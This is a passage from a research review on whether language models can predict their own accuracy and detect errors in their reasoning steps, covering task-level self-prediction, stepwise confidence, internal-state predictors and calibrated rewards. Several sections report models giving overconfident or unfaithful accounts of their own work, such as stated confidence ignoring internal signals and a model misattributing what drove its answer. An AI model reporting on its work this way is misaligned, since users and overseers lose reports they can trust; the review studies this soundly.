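The model is unusually good at reading text and unusually bad at mathematics with diagrams, and its predictions are in the right direction for both. However, they are in the wrong direction for finding details, which is its greatest relative strength. Across all 11 kinds of task, the correlation between its predicted and actual relative strengths is +0.33.

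A model can still get a positive score without self-knowledge. If every model predicts that reading text will be easy, the prediction will happen to fit those that are unusually good at it. Kim and Moon therefore repeated the calculation for each model, using the other models' predictions about themselves. Averaged over the 26 open models, a model's own predictions scored +0.12 and the other models' predictions scored −0.01. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to +0.263, so the open models may have a little self-knowledge, but the evidence doesn't establish it. With other example questions, a model's own predictions scored between +0.02 and +0.05 on average.

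### Facts, law, mathematics and code

Experiments on text give similar results, even though text avoids the problem that a model may not notice it has misperceived an image. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reports an experiment with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. The models stated only whether they could answer each question, so the results concern single questions rather than kinds of question. For each pair of models, the researchers checked whether the one that was more confident on a question also did better on it. The average correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.037 on factual questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small correlations disappeared in pairs of models with similar overall accuracy.

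On a second mathematics benchmark, an average of 0.072 did not disappear. This was only an apparent exception, because models trained to reason were solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it, and reporting the result. Such a report isn't advance knowledge, but it could still be a useful flag for someone who doesn't mind running an attempt to get it.

The experiment also compared a model's own judgment with the consensus of all the models. The researchers asked one representative model the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the consensus was better at predicting which questions the representative model would get right. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own judgment had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the consensus had only 0.532.

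Models seem to predict their own performance somewhat better on coding than on other skills. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. All the models overestimated their success, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models became less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they couldn't as their general ability rose.

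OpenAI and Anthropic have since superseded all the models that Barkan and colleagues tested, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these experiments, only Kim and Moon's included the more recent GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 was underconfident by 18 points, so the Claude models' overconfidence may have kept falling until it became underconfidence, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

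Forecasting matters most for the grant example, but the evidence on it is thin. Liu and colleagues cite work suggesting that some proprietary models are better than people at identifying which of their predictions about American football games will be right, but caution that such experiments often use fewer than 50 examples. Even a solid result would show only that a model can rank its forecasts against each other, while the grant model also has to rate its forecasts as less reliable than its arithmetic.

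### Learning from past successes and failures

A developer could tell a model how it has done before. Kim and Moon added a record of up to 15 earlier questions of the same kind to the prompt, with the model's answers and whether each was correct. With 15 questions, the average error in the open models' predictions fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. But using the share of correct answers in the record as the prediction gave an error of only 9 points. The best estimate from the same record, which pulls that share towards the other models' average, had an error of 6. Most of the improvement came from telling the model which answers were correct, because the same answers without that information reduced the error only to 19 points.

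The models also relied on records that weren't theirs. When Kim and Moon told a model that another model's record was its own, its predictions moved 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records. A record is therefore evidence that a model can use much as a person could, and it covers only the kind of task it lists. For a part that the developer has already tested, printing the measured reliability next to it would be simpler and more accurate.

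Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience also changes what models do. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the contracts it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its solution had worked. The researchers instructed it to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

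Some models learned to be more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The gains came mostly from declining more often, since the models' ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. Declining more often helps if a model is better than chance at judging which tasks it is more likely to solve. For example, a hypothetical model that can solve 50 of 100 tasks, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure, earns nothing if it accepts them all. If it declines the 50 it is least confident about and can solve 35 of the rest, it earns $20.

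All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the models already act on their confidence, and that improving how they hand tasks back requires fixing the confidence. However, the contracts used only tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed. A model could therefore choose perfectly by recognising tasks that are hard for all models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it knows its particular weaknesses.

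Working through a longer task didn't reliably improve models' estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in real software, using up to 70 actions per bug, and estimated their chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the tasks, was the only one that became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason did no better than the others. All these estimates concern the whole task; the next section covers whether models notice the particular step that went wrong.

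### Training models to predict their accuracy

A record covers only kinds of task that the model has already tried. Kim and Moon therefore trained three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of training. The training data covered 31 narrower kinds of task and 109 image conditions, and the correct reply was the model's measured accuracy. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on unseen kinds by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, their average prediction was within about 2 points of their actual accuracy.

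Kim and Moon also trained each model on the accuracy of another model, chosen for its different strengths and weaknesses, to test whether the models had learned anything about themselves beyond their average accuracy. They then asked which of two unseen kinds of task the trained model would do better on.

| Model | Right before training | Trained on its own accuracy | Trained on another model's accuracy |
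|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 50% | 68% | 52% |

The other models' average is right in 94% to 96% of these pairs. Two of the three models chose better after training on another model's results than after training on their own. GLM-4.6V-Flash's own results can't explain its apparent success. Its partial correlation rose from about 0 to +0.36 after training on them, but it rose to +0.40 after training on the accuracy of a model that tends to be strong where GLM-4.6V-Flash is weak.

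The training still had practical value. Kim and Moon simulated a system that hands over all the questions of the kind it expects to do worst on, then the next worst, and so on, to a helper that is always right. On their scale, a random order scores 0 and the ideal order scores 1. The 26 open models scored 0.02 before training. The three trained models rose from 0.10 to 0.59 on average, or to 0.49 when they learned from another model's accuracy, while the other models' average scored 0.84. A developer who has other models' results for each kind of task should therefore use those first. (A later section covers training that directly rewards the choice between solving a task and delegating it.)

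*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* helps explain why a model's learning about its own accuracy doesn't carry over. The training that improved confidence in its ten models taught them to predict, before answering a question, the probability they would give to the correct option. A small added component made these predictions from the model's internal state, so the models did not state them in words. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training. The test questions came from topics left out of training, so this looks like the general self-knowledge that Kim and Moon failed to produce.

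But the predictions were often tracking something else. *Consistency* is the extent to which a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. For a question with *M* options, to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M, it is

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Consistency is 0 when the model gives all options the same probability and 1 when it gives one option all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, for a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if not. A prediction that tracks consistency is the same whether or not the favoured option is correct.

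On medical questions, the trained predictions of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or general science, the predictions went back to tracking consistency. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency.

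Consistency is still a useful signal, because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right, but it doesn't reveal errors the model makes every time. Suppose the grant model forecasts that any team from a famous university will deliver, and 40% of those teams do not. The model will give the same forecast every time a user asks, so a flag based on consistency will never appear. The model could learn to flag such forecasts by training on past forecasts with known outcomes, but what it learned from budgets or eligibility rules probably wouldn't help. The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning first, and larger models that reason may behave differently.

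Kim and Moon trained their models to imitate correct replies, and they acknowledge that another method might work better. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning on a wider range of questions about a model's own behaviour. Their benchmark has nine kinds of question, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. They measure skill as the improvement over a simple rule that knows only how often each outcome occurs. If a model changes its answer in 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting "no change", but its skill is then 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 out of a maximum of 1.

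In one of the nine tasks, the model sees a prompt divided into three components and predicts which of them, if removed, would most change its answer. One prompt asks how many hours two people need for a puzzle and adds an instruction to give a number smaller than the calculated one. Claude Opus 4.7 named that instruction as the most influential component, although it had ignored the instruction in all five of its answers. The request to convert the result to hours actually had the most influence. A model's breakdown of its verdict on a grant could be unfaithful in the same way.

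Reinforcement learning raised the average skill of three open models, from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.080 to 0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the gain came from better formatting, because the benchmark counts replies it can't parse as wrong. Zeng and colleagues calculate that better self-reports account for 45% of the improvement in raw scores for Llama, 38% for GPT-OSS and 88% for Qwen, which improved least. Training Llama to imitate correct replies on a single task lowered its average skill across the benchmark to −0.069, because it often produced gibberish on the other tasks. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the average to as much as 0.070.

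The method of training therefore matters, and Kim and Moon's results don't rule out that reinforcement learning could teach a model its weaknesses. But there is little encouragement in Zeng and colleagues' results on the task closest to Kim and Moon's, in which a model sees a question and the correct answer, then predicts how likely its own answer is to match. After training on all the tasks, the three models' skill on this one was between −0.044 and 0.026, about the same as always predicting their average accuracy. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for a model that predicts its own behaviour. On one task, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did, while Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted themselves better than the other did.

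### Missing knowledge or unstated knowledge

These failures may occur because models lack information about their weaknesses, or because they have it but leave it out of their reports. The difference matters for training, because rewarding honest reports can only bring out information that a model has.

Kim and Moon found the clearest evidence for unstated knowledge when they had each model answer five questions of every kind, without telling it whether it was right. They recorded the probability the model gave to its own replies, averaged over the word fragments in each reply so that long replies didn't automatically look improbable. They then recalculated the partial correlation using this *answer probability* instead of the stated prediction. The average rose from +0.12 to +0.26, and it was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. Using other models' answer probabilities on the same questions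 gave a correlation of −0.01, so the signal is specific to each model.

The two proprietary models that make their probabilities available both showed a larger gap between stated predictions and answer probabilities. GPT-6 Luna scored −0.03 with its stated predictions and +0.46 with its answer probabilities, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored −0.45 and +0.16. When the answer probabilities came from all the questions of each kind instead of five, the scores rose to +0.78 and +0.49. Asking models to state their confidence doesn't recover the signal in these probabilities. When the open models did so right after each answer, they averaged only +0.13.

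The experiment on facts, law and mathematics supports the same conclusion. It tested a very simple program that takes the question and the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, and measures features such as length and counts of words like "maybe" and "wait". On the legal questions, the program reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's own verdict. It also beat the model's verdict on general knowledge and on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. The program was trained on labelled outcomes and the model was not, so the comparison favours the program. Still, the model's reasoning contained more information than its verdict reflected.

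The evidence for such information is weaker before a model starts work. Kim and Moon trained another simple program to predict a model's accuracy from its internal state just before the model gave its own prediction. The program predicted a model's weaknesses no better from that model's state than from the states of other models. It had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from, so it could easily have missed such information.

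The answer probability is closely related to consistency, so it should miss the errors that a model makes confidently every time. Missing knowledge seems the better explanation for those errors. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* suggests that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model distinguishes the two. The answer probability is also too weak a signal to be the only basis for deciding what to hand over. In Kim and Moon's simulation, a ranking based on the answer probability from five questions per kind scored 0.11, compared with 0.84 for the other models' average.

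Reasoning before predicting might help, since it lets a model try a few examples first. Nearly all of Kim and Moon's results come from models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest level. When they turned it on for two open models, Gemma-4-31B improved from 64% to 78% of pairs correct, and Qwen3.8-27B from 21% to 56%. Two models are too few to establish that reasoning helps in general. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long reasoning made self-assessment worse even though it improved the answers.

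If a model's weaknesses become apparent only once it has tried a task, training could still teach it to report them then. Kim and Moon made a first attempt with Qwen3.5-9B, which learned to state its accuracy on a kind of task after seeing five of its own unmarked answers. On degraded images, its predictions matched its particular weaknesses better when it was trained on its own accuracy than when it was trained on other models' accuracy. However, a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well, and neither model picked up which kinds of task Qwen3.5-9B was particularly weak at. A developer who wants warnings about a model's weaknesses might therefore get as much from a second model that reads the first one's work.

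## Whether models detect errors in single steps of their own reasoning

The grant model can flag the occasional budget that it adds up wrongly only if it detects the mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models detect such mistakes as they make them. This experiment and most others in this section examine parts of an answer, but nearly all of these are steps in mathematics or in questions with a definite answer.

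### Confidence stated after each step

Theron had four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters attempt school and competition mathematics problems, eight times each. After every step, the model wrote two percentages: its confidence that the step was correct, and its confidence that all the steps so far were correct. Theron kept only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the errors weren't simply due to problems beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each attempt, using the reference solution but without seeing the percentages. To check this judge, Theron gave it 200 solutions that people had already marked. It identified the exact faulty step in 85 of the 100 solutions with errors and accepted 97 of the 100 correct solutions. The experiment produced 2,017 attempts that contained an error.

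The models' confidence percentages barely changed when they made errors. At the first error step, average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at less than 2% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that far at 4.1% of comparable steps in correct solutions.

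The models also didn't account for their doubts about earlier steps. If each step confidence assumes the earlier steps are right, the second percentage should equal the product of the step confidences so far. But it was mostly the same as the first percentage, the confidence in the current step. At the first error, Qwen's second percentage was on average 9 points higher than the product.

Theron counted the first error step and every step after it as off track, so late steps are off track more often than early ones. A step's position alone therefore predicts whether it is off track, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. A model whose confidence dropped by a point per step, whatever it wrote, would appear to detect errors. Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps in the same position, such as the third steps of different solutions, and averaging over positions. The AUROC was then between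 0.500 and 0.561, at best slightly better than guessing.

### Doubt that the experimenter adds

Theron also tested what the models would do if their confidence did fall. He cut solutions off just after the first error step, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same after correct steps. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The last column gives the share of flags that must be right for inserting low percentages to do more good than harm.

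| Model | AUROC within position | Right answer after an error, 95% → 10% | Right answer after a correct step, 95% → 10% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.537 | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.561 | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.525 | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 0.500 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

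A low confidence percentage doesn't identify the error, but planting one still made all four models more likely to recover. The effect was usually larger when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%. With this instruction, Phi-4 recovered in 38.5% of continuations after a planted confidence of 10%, compared with 3.5% after a planted 95%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models have some control but hardly any monitoring.

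They also act on doubt that has no basis. With the instruction to re-examine, planted doubt at a correct step made Llama go back over its work in 92% of continuations, and its success rate fell from 76% to 53%. If planting doubt at an error raises the success rate by *g*, and planting it at a correct step lowers the rate by *h*, the break-even share of correct flags is

π* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

For Llama without the instruction, this share is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. With the instruction, it ranges from 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral. The formula also treats each flag separately, but a monitor that checks every step has many chances to interrupt correct reasoning. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the first error is at step six, it reaches that error without a false alarm only 77% of the time.

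These results qualify an earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues (2024). As Theron describes it, models could not locate their reasoning errors but could correct them once told where they were. When Theron added a sentence identifying the step that seemed to contain an error, his models reached the right answer in 13% to 43% of continuations. Knowing the location clearly helps, but a user who received such a flag would often still have to correct the error.

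Theron's models are small, and none was trained with the reinforcement learning that teaches newer models to check and revise their work at length. He warns that the results may not extend to models with 70 billion parameters or more, or to reasoning models. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of a large reasoning model.

The closest evidence comes from *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked models whether each step of a solution was correct and used the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence. For two mid-sized reasoning models, Phi-4-reasoning and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the AUROC on three datasets was between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar for whole answers. As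 an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model reasons, the probability it assigns to its eventual answer rises about equally fast whether that answer is right or wrong. Reasoning at length may therefore not be enough to make a model's confidence respond to its errors, but these models are far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Finding errors in finished solutions

Models might find errors more easily in a finished solution than while writing one. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark from the team behind the Qwen models, tests error detection in finished solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts marked the earliest error, if any, in each of its 3,400 solutions. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. Only the earliest one counts, since later steps may correctly use a wrong result.

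A model must name the first error step or state that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes how the benchmark combines the results. If *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names the exact step, and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, the score is

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that reports an error in every solution scores 0, however many errors it finds. One that finds 80% of the errors but rejects half of the correct solutions scores 0.62.

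Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) recounts that when the benchmark appeared, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o but behind o1-mini. A year later, *OPV* (2025) reported that most reasoning models could tell whether a solution contained an error, with F1 above 90%. Most open models still had trouble locating the error. The benchmark's solutions come from older models that didn't reason at length, and their errors tend to be elementary. High scores therefore don't show that a model can find the subtler errors of current models.

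Newer benchmarks are harder. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses two of them, Hard2Verify and DeltaBench, which have much longer solutions. On Hard2Verify, the best *process reward models* (separate models trained to score single steps) reach only 0.35 to 0.60 on a step-level variant of F1. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the search for the first error to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic.

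*AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that use software tools to carry out tasks, which is closer to how a grant model might work through an application. The strongest model tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *AgentProcessBench* suggests that one early mistake causes later ones that are easier to recognise. A model with this weakness would tend to direct the user to a wrong total instead of the misread figure that caused it. Google has since released stronger models, so current scores are probably higher.

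### Correct steps that models reject

A checker that finds most errors can still be of little use if it also flags sound work. Mittal and Arike's models reported errors in about half of the unaltered solutions. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports even more rejections when a reasoning model judged single steps. QwQ-32B scored the steps of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 0 to 9, and any score below 7 counted as a rejection. On three competition questions that the small model could solve, QwQ-32B rejected 50% to 81% of the steps in solutions that reached the right answer. It also rejected up to 64% of the steps in its own solutions.

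These figures probably overstate the problem. A right answer doesn't prove every step was correct, and QwQ-32B may have given a low score to a step that was clumsy or pointless but not wrong. Even so, four reasoning models gave the same solutions average scores ranging from 1.9 to 8.9, so the scores depended heavily on which model was judging. Zhao and colleagues think steps are hard to judge partly because the argument is unfinished and it may not yet be clear what a step is for. If so, it may be better to review the parts of a grant assessment once all of them are written.

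False rejections matter more when most parts are right. In 100 applications, the grant model gets 65 parts wrong and 435 right. A checker that flagged all the wrong parts and half of the right ones would produce about 283 flags, and only 23% of them would be correct. That is below the break-even share for all four of Theron's models in the table. When a flag is wrong, a model may replace a sound part with something worse. A person may only lose time checking it, but few users would keep checking flags if about three in four were wrong.

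### Predictors that read the model's internal state

A developer can use a separate predictor to score each step and flag the unreliable ones, instead of asking the model or a judge. Process reward models do this by reading the text of a solution. They usually have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their training requires a label for every step. People can provide the labels, or a program can continue the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This counting doesn't work for proofs or plans, where a right final result doesn't show that the steps were right. Automatically inferred step labels can also be poor, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on them.

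*Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) develops a much smaller alternative called an *uncertainty head*. While the model writes a step, the head reads the model's attention to the preceding few words or word fragments and the probabilities of the most likely next ones. It processes these signals, averages the result over the step and outputs a probability that the step is correct. The head has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the model itself stays unchanged. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the same work, adds a variant that reads the model's internal state at every layer.

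To train these predictors, Ni and colleagues had a model write three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that had written the solutions then labelled every step, with access to the correct answers. Training took four hours on one graphics processor. Ni and colleagues give the cost of the labels as $200 in one passage and more than $2,000 in another. The predictor ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the process reward models.

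The table compares methods for finding wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions. The methods are scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are wrong as the method flags more steps. Flagging steps at random would score about the share of all steps that are wrong.

| Source of the score for each step | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
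|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| The model's probability that the step is true | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Process reward model with the best overall score | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ReProbe, labels from the model itself | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The model was no better than random at judging its own steps in mathematics, while a small predictor using the model's internal state did almost as well as the best process reward model. The predictor was trained only on mathematics but did better than the process reward models on planning and general knowledge. It also worked for Phi-4 and for two Qwen3 models that reasoned freely instead of in numbered steps.

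However, the predictor scored 0.63 on mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B, the larger of those two models, compared with 0.75 for the best process reward model. The predictor scored only about 0.30 on Qwen3-32B's answers to general-knowledge questions. A predictor also works only for the model it was trained on, and using it requires access to the model's internal state, which ordinary users of commercial assistants don't have.

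A model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for a trained predictor. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of the words in a step had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.41 for the two reasoning models. A value below 0.5 means that wrong steps tended to get higher probabilities than right ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in small reasoning models. In 95% of clearly wrong steps, the model had given more than 95% probability to nearly every word, compared with 38% of all steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models were mechanically completing a familiar pattern. Kim and Moon found that answer probabilities gave some information about which kinds of task a model is weak at, but for single steps, a high probability can be a sign of error.

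### Comparing a step with other solutions

When the model's internal state isn't available, a developer can compare several sampled solutions to the same problem. Correct solutions may differ in wording and order, but they usually reach the same intermediate results, such as the costs of the pencils and the notebooks in a shopping problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues use this similarity in *stepwise confidence attribution*, which gives a step high confidence if it resembles steps in correct solutions.

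The method samples 20 solutions per question and requires labels for which final answers are right, but not for which steps are. In the simpler version, a small language model measures how closely a step matches each correct solution, and the average of these scores is used as the confidence in that step. The other version represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. It finds the structure that a solution shares with the correct ones, then trains a small network on 2,000 graphs to predict which steps belong to that shared structure. After training, the network can score a single new solution without being given the right answer.

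The graph version had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.81 across three models and three datasets, with the lowest values on competition mathematics. These figures include every wrong step, even those that follow from an earlier error. When Liu, Chen and colleagues counted only the first error in each solution, on questions that require combining several facts, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.79. In a manual check, the lowest-confidence step matched the one a person judged wrong in 40 of 50 faulty solutions by the 32-billion-parameter model and 30 of 50 by Phi-4-reasoning.

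False alarms were fairly rare, since only 15% to 22% of the 20% of steps with the lowest confidence were correct. However, the reported accuracies imply that only about 40% to 70% of all steps were correct. For a model that gets 87% of its parts right, more of the flags would be false alarms.

The scores also helped models correct wrong answers. After a wrong answer, models got a second attempt with feedback that the answer was wrong, either alone or along with the steps that had low confidence. Including these steps raised the success rate by up to 13.5%. However, a user of the grant model usually wouldn't know that the answer was wrong.

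Resemblance to correct solutions is useful only if someone can identify the correct solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues replaced the known answers with the majority answer among the samples. For Phi-4-reasoning, whose majority answers were mostly right, the AUROC stayed at 0.66. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 28% of the solutions selected this way matched the known answers, and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. As with consistency, this method would miss a mistake that a model makes every time, because the mistake would become part of the shared structure and get high confidence.

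### Scoring steps or the whole answer

Scoring each step can be worthwhile even if the user only wants to know whether the whole answer is sound. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared step-by-step scoring with scoring the complete response. A Llama model solved school mathematics problems with a calculator and answered series of questions about a text. Various scorers then rated either the complete response or each step given the earlier ones. In the stepwise version, a single suspicious step flagged the whole response.

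Stepwise scoring usually did better. The best scorer was a second Llama model trained on examples with labelled steps. When it rated steps instead of whole responses, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.95 on the series of questions and from 0.84 to 0.91 on mathematics. The approach also worked on clinical notes, where a similar scorer reached 0.94 on a private set of questions. Stepwise scoring can also expose bad reasoning behind a right answer. This occurred in 60 of 879 mathematics solutions, and the trained scorer caught 60% of them when it rated steps and 37% when it rated whole solutions.

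But scoring each step was sometimes much worse than scoring the whole solution. GPT-4.1-mini, which received no special training as a scorer, had an AUROC of 0.88 for whole mathematics solutions and only 0.67 for steps. Perhaps a capable judge does better when it can see the argument's conclusion, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' point about unfinished reasoning. A score based on the model's word probabilities fell from 0.65 for whole solutions to 0.40 for steps. Mavi and colleagues attribute the drop to the calculator's results, which interrupt the model's own text. Asking the model for its confidence in each mathematics step gave 0.55, about the same as asking about the whole solution.

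The series of questions also gives some evidence that errors cluster. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly, and a series had 13.5 questions on average. If errors were independent, the model would answer every question correctly in about 6% of series of that length, but it did so in 16% of the series. Some of the difference comes from variation in series length, but some probably comes from later questions depending on earlier answers.

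### What the gap between stated and internal signals shows

Two of Theron's models also appear in experiments on internal signals, so the gap is hard to explain by a difference between models. Phi-4 stated practically the same confidence at every step, right or wrong, yet Ni and colleagues trained a predictor on its internal state that found many of its wrong steps. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and four other models reasoned from text containing planted errors. A simple predictor using Llama's internal state detected the errors with an AUROC of up to 0.997, but the models' stated confidence mostly did not reflect them.

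The experiments show that a model's internal state contains information from which a trained program can predict errors. They don't show that the model can recognize its errors and is failing to report them, because it may have no way of using that information when it writes a percentage. The predictors also had the advantage of learning from labelled steps, and Ni and colleagues' labels came from judges that had seen the right answers.

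Much of the information may not be specific to the model either. Process reward models take only the text as input, and the best of them find wrong steps about as well as ReProbe does. The internal state does seem to add some information, because combining the two kinds of score usually worked better than using either alone. On competition mathematics, a process reward model scored 0.59, an uncertainty head 0.53 and the combination 0.61. A stricter test would be to train the same kind of predictor on the internal state of a different model given the same solution, as Kim and Moon did for kinds of task. If that predictor did equally well, the signal would reflect information available to any competent reader of the solution.

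The near-perfect result for planted errors also needs caution, because a planted error can look out of place in the surrounding text, and a predictor might respond to that instead of to the mistake. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared true and false continuations of the same reasoning. The best single component of a model's internal state distinguished them with only 85% accuracy. They tested calibration only on final answers, so it isn't clear whether their predictor's probabilities would be calibrated for single steps.

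Detecting an error also doesn't establish whether it affects the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, the predictor's score didn't indicate whether a planted error would reach that answer.

Theron offers three possible reasons why models fail to report errors. Writing a step may commit a model to treating it as true, the model may be unable to judge the step, or it may register doubt internally but fail to express it as a number. The results for Phi-4 fit the last explanation for at least some errors. Ni and colleagues' labels also support this explanation, since a model that saw the right answer could label its own steps well enough to train a good predictor. But seeing the right answer makes judging much easier, so a model may still be unable to judge its steps when it doesn't know the answer. Theron did not ask models to assess their own steps afterwards in a fresh prompt, which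 would help separate the explanations.

The gap gives developers a reason to try training the model to report wrong steps, because the labels used to train a small predictor to find those steps could also be used to train the model. Such labels would work for the budget arithmetic, where a judge can check each step against the right total. They would be less useful for the delivery forecast, because a team can fail to deliver even when every step of the reasoning about it was sensible. In that case, the label can only come from the outcome.

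## Rewarding accurate confidence in each claim

Once someone has established which parts of a judgment were wrong, the developer needs a reward that encourages the model to report them. The usual reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which teaches the model to guess. Suppose the grant model has to say when the applicants won an earlier award, and its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

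*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) credits this argument to Kalai and colleagues, who also proposed a remedy. The prompt states a confidence target *t*. A right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 3 points for a target of 75%. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, with a random target for each question. The target had little effect on the model, which declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its confidence as a number and the reward depended on that number.

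### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a claim is true with probability *p* and the model states confidence *q*. The squared error is (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false, so the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

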